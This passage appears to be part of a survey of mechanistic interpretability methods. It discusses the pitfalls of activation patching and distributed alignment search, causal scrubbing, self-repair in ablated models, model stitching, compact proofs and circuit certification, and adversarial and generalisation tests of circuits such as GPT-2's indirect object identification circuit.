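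Forcing h2 to 5 while x is 4 reveals h2's outgoing weight. But h2 is normally off when x is 4, so it doesn't lower the output for that input. The patched run returns −6. The unpatched network also returns −6 for one input, 26, but with h1 at 26 and h2 at 16. So a patched run and a normal run can give the same output in different ways.

### States that no input produces

Hybrid states are hard to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers the states that a layer reaches on natural inputs. It proves that patching any of the activations between these states always produces another natural state only if each activation can take any of its values regardless of the others. Activations that depend on the same input generally don't vary so freely.

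Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the part of a layer's activations to patch. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states usually are from each other. Findings based on these methods may still be correct. For example, if a patched state differs from a natural one only in a direction that the next weights multiply by zero, the difference can't affect anything later.

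In other cases the difference is misleading. Grant and colleagues built a circuit with three ReLU units that answers A if any of them is on, and B otherwise. Natural examples of A turn on either the first or the second unit, and natural examples of B turn on none. They added the average difference between the classes to two examples of B, and both answers changed to A. But in one example, the change came entirely from the third unit, which no natural example activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would take both changes as confirmation that the intervention had found how the circuit recognises A.

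A patched state can also pass a test in one context and produce an abnormal output in another. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. The same patched example still got the answer A with the context at 0, but at 0.9 it got C, which no natural example would get at that value. They say that detecting all such changes would require testing every possible context, which isn't feasible.

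As a partial remedy, they trained DAS with a penalty for moving patched states away from natural states that represent the same things. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still had the intended effect over 99 per cent of the time. Maps that kept patched states closer to natural ones also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without reducing accuracy.

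Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. In the small network, for example, setting h2 to 0.1 when x is 9 produces a state very close to a natural one, but it still switches on a unit that is off for every input up to 10.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) often patches a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component, because networks can spread a feature over many neurons. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a patch can change the output as expected without using the network's normal route.

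Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and an output of 2·h2 + h3, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from h3. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally changes their sum from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1. This makes h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, while h3 is still 1. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

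The patch works by driving h2, which is normally dormant, with information about the input that h1 carries but the network does not use. If we judged only by the output, we would conclude that the network stores its input in the direction we patched.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to supply the right name in sentences like the one about John handing milk to somebody. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first. They searched once in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure of 100 per cent means that the preference disappeared on average, and a negative figure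 means that it grew.

| What they patched | Layer of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the ignored part makes little difference in the residual stream, as we would expect if the network uses the direction. In the layer of neurons, removing it eliminates most of the effect, although patching that part alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

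Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' claim that the network leaves the pathway dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between dormant and working directions is artificial in the three-unit example, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the working one. But they argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. Whether a direction has a role of its own therefore depends partly on how we divide up the network.

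Tanyel and Ayvaz do not need to decide which directions are dormant. They compare the effect of patching a learned part of a state with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. In the earlier table for the small network, replacing h1 alone changed the output by 11, while replacing both units changed it by only 1, because h2 changed it by 10 in the opposite direction. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts always add up in this way. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole because the rest of the state has an opposite effect, not because the part isolates a feature more cleanly.

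Patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) often changes a model's output more than patching the whole state does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching a learned direction in the final state changed the judgement of a film review three times as much as patching the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding it for larger effects. Inside the networks, the usual version of DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. These results suggest that the excess comes largely from the training objective and is weak evidence of what the direction does in an ordinary run.

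### Scrambling everything that a hypothesis says doesn't matter

Patching one site tests one part of an explanation, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a whole hypothesis by replacing many activations at once. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations researchers can swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. They make those swaps at random and check whether the behaviour changes.

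Redwood Research studied a network that determines whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Suppose we think one part of such a network computes only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and another part computes only whether a closing bracket ever comes too early. We can run the network on "(())" and replace the first part's activations with those from ")(", which also has equal numbers. We can replace the second part's activations with those from "(((", in which no closing bracket comes too early. Neither ")(" nor "(((" is balanced, but if our hypothesis is correct, the network should still classify "(())" as balanced.

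*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate claims about what information every part of a model contains and how the model combines it. If a component has no role in the hypothesis, researchers can give it activations from any input. Each part has to perform its role while its neighbours' activations come from other inputs, so scrubbing is a fairly direct test of whether roles are independent of context within one network.

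The result of the test can depend on which inputs supply the replacement values. Suppose we test the hypothesis that h2 is irrelevant in the small network with c = −2. If we replace h2 with its value on random inputs from 0 to 10, the hypothesis passes for every base input in that range. If we also draw from inputs up to 20, it fails, because replacing h2 with its value on input 15 changes an output of 4 to −6.

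A failure can also be ambiguous. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the network may be reacting to a hybrid state that scrubbing created and that never occurs naturally. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that different metrics and corruption methods could lead to different interpretations, and they had tentative evidence that some corruptions push models into unusual states. Random replacements can also miss a combination that matters, so Hadad and colleagues certify circuits against a continuous range of replacements.

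### Components that compensate for missing ones

Removing a component, or "ablating" it, changes the context of the remaining components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so could encourage a network to develop backups.

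In GPT-2's circuit for supplying names, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that when researchers ablate these heads, the model compensates, partly because a backup head starts to help and partly because heads that normally work against the right name have less effect. The same paper cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in favour of it. Because so much cancels out, researchers can't infer a component's effect on the answer from its own contribution.

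Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed such self-repair partly to a few neurons and partly to normalisation. In the earlier example, normalisation turned activations of 3 and 4 into about 0.85 and 1.13. If we ablate the component that produced the 4, the 3 becomes about 1.41 instead of 0.85. The remaining activation now has a larger effect, although the component that produced it still outputs 3.

Normalisation does not explain all of the compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method for finding backup heads in GPT-2 Small with the normalisation fixed at its values from the intact model. The method's score for telling backup heads from others rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If rescaling had created the apparent backups, the score should have fallen. The score also depended on which heads were ablated first. With the known name movers, it was 0.944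 on one set of new prompts, but with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it averaged 0.397.

Later layers cannot always compensate for changes to earlier ones. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance sometimes dropped immediately after the change but recovered by the final layer. In the version of TabPFN tested, however, performance typically did not recover from changes to early layers.

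*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another in ordinary runs, several times on nearly every token. If so, self-repair is not only a response to damage introduced by experiments, and what a layer contributes to the final output usually depends on how later layers respond to it.

In one sense, a backup head's role never changes. Its weights, which specify how it would respond to any activations, are the same before and after the ablation. The ablation changes the activations it receives. Whether the head helps to supply the name therefore depends on other heads as well as its own weights, and a researcher who observes it only in ordinary runs may see no reason to include it in the circuit.

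### Activations from a fine-tuned model

Some components seem to keep their roles in new contexts. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned (further trained) versions of it. The task was to keep track of objects. Given a text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, the model had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82 per cent of the time.

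Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that achieved the full 66 per cent with all the other heads held at their average values. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. Groups of heads also kept the same functions. Some passed on the position of the right object in the text, and others, called Value Fetchers, used the position to retrieve the object. However, the fine-tuned models also used additional heads, and their own circuits contained about 175 heads.

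To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same text and patched the outputs of the fine-tuned model's heads into the corresponding heads of Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and patching the outputs of the heads that transmit positions also improved its accuracy considerably.

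This is good evidence that Llama-7B's later layers can use what the fine-tuned heads produce. It is weaker evidence that the heads themselves would work as well in Llama-7B, because the experiment moved their outputs and not their weights. Those outputs already included the benefit of every earlier improvement in the fine-tuned model, so moving them could help even if the heads themselves had not improved. *Weight Patching* (2026), which also compares paired models on the same input, makes the related point that activation patching finds where a signal takes effect, which can be a place that only passes the signal on or collects it.

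The fine-tuned models all started from Llama-7B's weights, so the network around the heads was largely the same before and after the move. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say more tasks and models are needed to find out whether such stability is typical.

### Joining two different models

Model stitching connects networks that are less alike. A researcher takes the activations from the middle of one network, translates them with a fairly simple function, and feeds the result into the later layers of another network. Early attempts with language models were unreliable. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reported 11 attempts to classify film reviews by stitching together two sizes of GPT-2. Only 3 clearly beat guessing, with an accuracy of about 70 per cent.

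Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained the translation. It multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, and training makes the translated activations resemble the other model's activations on the same text. They measured how well the combined models predicted the next token. The table gives their average loss, for which lower is better. (Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.)

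| Pair of models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The later layers can use the translated activations, but every combination did worse than the smaller model alone. One GPT-2 combination came within 0.01 of it.

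Individual features varied more in how well they transferred. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model answer in a particular language and converted them for use in another Gemma model. The converted directions worked about as well as directions found in the second model for some languages, but hardly worked for others. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. In GPT-2, features that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features that respond to its meaning.

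One GPT-2 feature effectively switches an attention head off by making it attend to the start of the text. Chen and colleagues found that, after the transfer, the feature still did this to a head in the larger model, but it also switched attention on. They had no explanation for this opposite effect. The feature resembles the units u and u′ from the recombination argument, which matched internally but pushed their outputs in opposite directions because different weights were applied to them.

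The successes are also open to doubt because the translation was trained to make the two models fit. A function this simple can contribute much less to the fit than the powerful alignment maps described earlier, but it still contributes some. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a method that avoids training a translation by using "relative representations", which represent each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. Researchers can then join an encoder from one network to a decoder from another without further training. In this method, though, the decoder already works with relative representations, so the parts fit together partly because they share a format.

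### Intrinsic roles and similar surroundings

The object-tracking heads and many of GPT-2's structural features behaved as if their roles were intrinsic. The backup heads did not, because their contribution depended on whether other heads were present, and neither did the feature that switched attention both off and on. But the components that kept their roles had been moved between similar contexts. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are descended from Llama-7B, and each pair of stitched models came from one family and was trained on the same data.

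These experiments can't distinguish an intrinsic role from one that depends on surroundings the two networks share. Suppose we move a unit between a hundred networks and it raises the output in all of them. We would see this result if raising the output were intrinsic to the unit, but also if the unit's outgoing weight were simply +1 in every network. A single network in which that weight is −1 would show that the role isn't intrinsic. To test whether a role is intrinsic, researchers therefore need to change the surroundings that could plausibly matter, not just repeat the move in more networks of the same kind.

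A failed transfer is also hard to interpret. If a translated direction does not make the larger model answer in Finnish, for example, the larger model may use that direction differently, or the translation may be inaccurate. If a patch produces the expected answer, we cannot tell from the output alone whether the network normally gets the answer that way or the patch activated a pathway that no real input would activate.

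## Whether a mechanistic account can be shown to hold on every input

Patching experiments test a network on a sample of inputs, which may leave out the ones where an explanation fails. Researchers can test some small networks on every input. A small network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 113², or 12,769, possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can run it on all of them quickly. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and language models accept much longer texts.

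A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. For example, the small network with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 10) has output h1 − 2·h2, and we can prove in two steps that this output never exceeds 10. If x is at most 10, h2 is off, so the output is x or, for negative x, zero. If x is more than 10, both units are on and the output is 20 − x, which is less than 10. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, and the proof is short because we know when each unit switches on. Several research groups have studied whether explanations of larger networks also lead to short proofs.

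### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to read a list of numbers and return the largest. Their main experiments used lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) such lists, few enough to test them all and compare the results with what a proof can establish. On average, the 151 networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the lists.

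These networks have a single attention head and no layers of neurons. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of the list's order, and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so a 63 gets about 40 times as much attention as a 60.

To turn this into a proof, they wrote a program that calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and proved that this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the program returns 95 per cent for a network, that network is right on at least 95 per cent of all lists. The complete proof consists of the mathematical argument and a record of the program's calculation.

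The explanation is a guide to which details the program can skip to save work. For each detail it skips, the program has to use the value that would be worst for accuracy, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it false. Researchers who test a circuit, by contrast, often set the omitted parts to their average values.

Two such programs can be written without explaining how the network works. One returns zero for every network, which is a valid but useless lower limit on accuracy. The other runs the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. Gross and colleagues wanted a program that gives a tighter limit than the first and runs faster than the second.

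The first shortcut works because the head averages information from different positions. Suppose the list is 5, 12, 40, 7. If the network gives the right answer for 5, 5, 40, 7 and for 12, 12, 40, 7, and for a few similar lists, it must also be right for the original list, because an average of the two cases can't be worse than both. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

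Other shortcuts analyze parts of the network separately, which can lose information. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is 40 and 10 when it is 50, while another adds 10 when it is 40 and 0 when it is 50. The total is 10 in both cases. But if the program finds each part's lowest value separately, it gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if the largest number were 40 and 50 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before finding the lowest values.

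| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts separately, with the averaging step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also treat parts separately, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

They tried 102 methods of proof and repeated the work on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, meaning that attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number. The strength of the guarantee is therefore some evidence of the explanation's quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess mechanistic explanations,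 however researchers found them, because the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues had difficulty shortening the proofs further. A product of several matrices determines how much attention each number gets. They could replace the whole product with a simple pattern with only a small error. But multiplying the matrices takes time, so they also tried to simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, so they had to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

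Suppose we add 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually within about 1 of zero. If the signs are all the same, the total is 100 or −100. A proof has to allow for a total that large unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up from layer to layer. If so, even a researcher who correctly understood every important part of a large network might be unable to prove much about it. They suggest that researchers may have to accept well-founded estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees about the worst case.

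### Proofs about sums and permutations

The networks in those experiments had no layers of neurons. These layers are harder to simplify because each neuron can switch on or off. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how such a layer works in the "pizza" networks described earlier, which add modulo 59.

On this account, the layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and its weights determine the rectangle's width and the point on the curve that sets its height. With 512 neurons, the sum is close to the true area, which has a simple formula and is the value the network has to compute.

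The formula for the area gives a guaranteed limit on the layer's error for every input, without running the network. The curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron measures it, the height can't be wrong by more than 2d. Adding up these limits for all the rectangles gives a single limit that holds for every pair of numbers. The limits were between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the correct value, while the actual errors, measured by running the network on every pair, were between 3 and 5 per cent.

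Any limit below 100 per cent is informative, but these limits were more than ten times too high, for a reason similar to the one Gross and colleagues found. Errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap next to a gap, and the researchers didn't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The guarantee also covers only how accurately the layer does one step, not how many sums the network gets right.

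Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees about networks' accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. All 100 networks got essentially all of the 14,400 pairs right.

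According to Wu and colleagues' explanation, the score of each possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer, and not on which pair the network received. If a network had exactly this symmetry, one pair would be enough to test them all. Real networks only come close, so the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network with perfect symmetry.
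2. Run it on one pair to find how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others.
3. Calculate how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which some of the lead must remain.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

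The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed did not fit their explanation, for instance because they lacked part of the structure it requires. Among the 55 networks where they found no such mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

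These networks are an unusually clear case of different mechanisms producing the same behaviour. They all had the same architecture and task and chose the same answers, so even a complete test of those answers could not show which networks fitted the explanation, but attempting to prove something about each network did.

It also showed that intervening on a network can produce evidence for an explanation that does not apply to that network. Another team had explained these networks in terms of groups of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike, and had supported this with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew could not work that way, and the results again supported the explanation. When they turned the other team's explanation into a proof, the proof guaranteed nothing for any network.

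However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because no rule determines how to translate an informal explanation into a guarantee. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the other explanation contains true observations, and that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

All these tasks are small enough to test exhaustively, so researchers could have measured the networks' accuracy without the proofs. The proofs show that some explanations can support claims about every input, but they don't show that researchers could support such claims about a language model.

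### Certifying a circuit for a region of inputs

Another approach is to prove that a circuit matches the full network on every input in a limited region. Hadad and colleagues define two properties of this kind. Let f_G be the full network's function, f_C the circuit's, and δ the largest difference in output we will tolerate.

A circuit is **input-robust** if, for every input z in the region,

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

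when the components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero. It is **patching-robust** if its output on certain chosen inputs stays within δ of the network's even when the components outside the circuit take any values that some input in the region would give them.

In the small network with c = −2, suppose the circuit is h1 alone and the tolerance is 1. If we hold h2 at zero, the circuit's output differs from the network's by 2(x − 10) when x is above 10. This difference reaches 1 at x = 10.5, so the circuit is input-robust from 0 to 10.5 but no further. If we instead fix the input at x = 4 and give h2 the values it has on other inputs, the output changes by twice h2. For values taken from inputs between 0 and 10.5, that change is also at most 1, so the circuit is patching-robust for the same region.

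Existing software can prove such limits for a single network, but these properties compare a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join a copy of the circuit to the full network, forming one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the software checks whether their outputs can ever differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the halves receive separate inputs. The full network processes an input from the region, and its activations replace those of the components outside the circuit in the other half.

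The experiments compared certified circuits with circuits found by testing samples, in image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks. The images were small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

| Images | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time per sampled circuit | Certified circuits that were input-robust | Time per certified circuit |
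|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 100% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On the digits, for example, they had about 16 neurons instead of 13. The results for patching were similar. All of the certified circuits were patching-robust, compared with between 33 and 63 per cent of those found by setting other components to zero or to their averages. Each certified circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

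The 100 per cent figures follow from the method, which keeps only circuits that pass the check. The low figures for sampled circuits are more informative, because they show how often a circuit that matched the network on the tested images stopped matching it when those images were changed slightly. But the regions are small neighbourhoods around particular images, so a certificate for one photograph of a dog doesn't cover a different photograph. Hadad and colleagues say that current verification software is too limited for the most advanced models.

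They also prove results about the size of circuits. Researchers often shrink a circuit by removing one component at a time until removing any single remaining component would change its behaviour. Suppose a network combines three components by XOR, and their values are x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A researcher who tried removing only one component at a time would keep both copies, although the first component is enough.

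Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time avoids this mistake if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and activations can mix freely. Activations mix freely if combining some activations from one input with the rest from another always gives a state that some input could produce. The small network does not satisfy this recombination principle for inputs from 0 to 20, as the hybrid states in the patching example showed.

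### Looking for a circuit's worst cases

Nobody has shown that any circuit found in a language model holds on every text, but we can look for texts on which these circuits fail. The best-known of them is GPT-2 Small's circuit for supplying the right name in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 and called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

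Wang and colleagues described a simple method for this task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and return the one left. Some attention heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. Others use this at the end of the text to reduce attention to "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name.

Researchers had usually judged such circuits by their average performance, but *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases. It tested the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, completes a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a smaller model, predicts which variable a piece of Python documentation will describe next.

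For each task they chose 1,000 prompts and ran the circuit on each of them 1,000 times, each time replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a different "patch" prompt. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between the circuit's probabilities and the full model's. The divergence is zero if the two match exactly. If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 14.6 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in two million.

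| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence | Average with matching patch prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

In the worst IOI case, the prompt described Tiffany and Sean going to a house and Sean giving a basketball to somebody. The model's first choice was "Tiffany". The circuit's first choice was "them", and its third was "Daniel", a name from the patch prompt. Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but the other four cases all involved basketballs.

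The test mixed activations from unrelated prompts, which can produce states that never occur naturally, so one could object that it was unfair. In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that nothing in the description of the IOI circuit depends on the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. They also ran a gentler test, in which the IOI patch prompts had the same place and object as the original and the patches for the other tasks matched in similar ways. The averages fell greatly (last column of the table), but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In such cases, the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or a name from the patch prompt.

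The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice matched the model's. Those cases predictably combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few possible answers, with a patch prompt whose year ended in 01, which allows nearly any answer.

The same researchers calculated what we can infer about rare failures from a random sample. With 31,236 independent samples, far fewer than the number of possible prompts, we can set an upper limit on the divergence and be 99.9 per cent confident that it holds for 99.9 per cent of cases. But the limit doesn't cover the remaining one case in a thousand, and it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. If we drew ten-token texts at random, the remaining cases would number about 10⁴⁴.

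### When the model succeeds and the explanation says it should fail

Researchers can also test an explanation on prompts where it makes a surprising prediction. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) put a sentence about Mary being happy before the one in which John gives somebody a drink. Each name then appears twice, so the method of discarding repeated names should leave none. Adding another sentence about Mary makes her name the most frequent, so the method should favour "John".

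GPT-2 Small nevertheless tended to give the right answer. The table shows how much higher "Mary" scored than "John" for the full model and for the circuit alone.

| Prompt | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit's lead divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary occurs once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

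The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit, which is by replacing every path outside it with average values. The IOI circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from "Mary", so those heads receive information only about "John" and always mark it as the name to avoid. The full model receives information about both names and is less certain.

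The circuit therefore gets the new prompts right for a reason that does not apply to the model. If Nainani and colleagues had checked only whether the circuit answered correctly, they would have concluded that it explained the new behaviour perfectly. They noticed the problem because they also compared the size of the circuit's lead with the model's.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the longer prompts. The new circuits contained every component of the original and shared 92 and 85 per cent of its connections. What they added was mainly paths from the extra names. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems right about the components, most of which keep their functions. But the description "discard any repeated name" made the wrong prediction, so an account of what components do together can fail on new inputs even when the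 list of components remains nearly correct.

Even small changes to the original task can alter the mechanism. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that GPT-2 uses subtly different mechanisms when a prompt begins with "Mary and John" and when it begins with "John and Mary", although the answer is the same.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

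Other researchers have trained networks to be easier to explain. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace.

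The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each task removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

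One circuit decides how many square brackets to use to close a list. If the list is inside another list, the model should close both. The circuit works in three steps:

1. It marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the text so far.
3. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another.

Averaging is a poor way to count. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, and that the second head treats any average above 0.1 as a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is high enough. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, and the model will close only one list. (These numbers are made up, but the real circuit has the same weakness.)

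Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. The full model made these mistakes as well as the isolated circuit, so studying the circuit had led them to a real failure on new inputs. They also report that unmatched opening brackets can mislead the model, which is another consequence of averaging.

This is better evidence for an explanation than a good score on familiar examples. It is not conclusive, because a model could do badly on long lists for other reasons. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them, which may mean that they use averages too or that long lists are hard. The mistake caused by unmatched brackets is a better test because it is more specific. Neither result rules out other kinds of mistakes, such as those caused by parts of the model that Gao and colleagues removed from the circuit.

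Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even in these models, a component may have several roles. The main components of the circuit for closing quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that models trained this way will ever match the most advanced ones.

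The project's lead author, writing online as leogao (2025), described the circuits as global rather than dependent on a particular example. This distinguishes them from attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time, but each circuit still explains only one task. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

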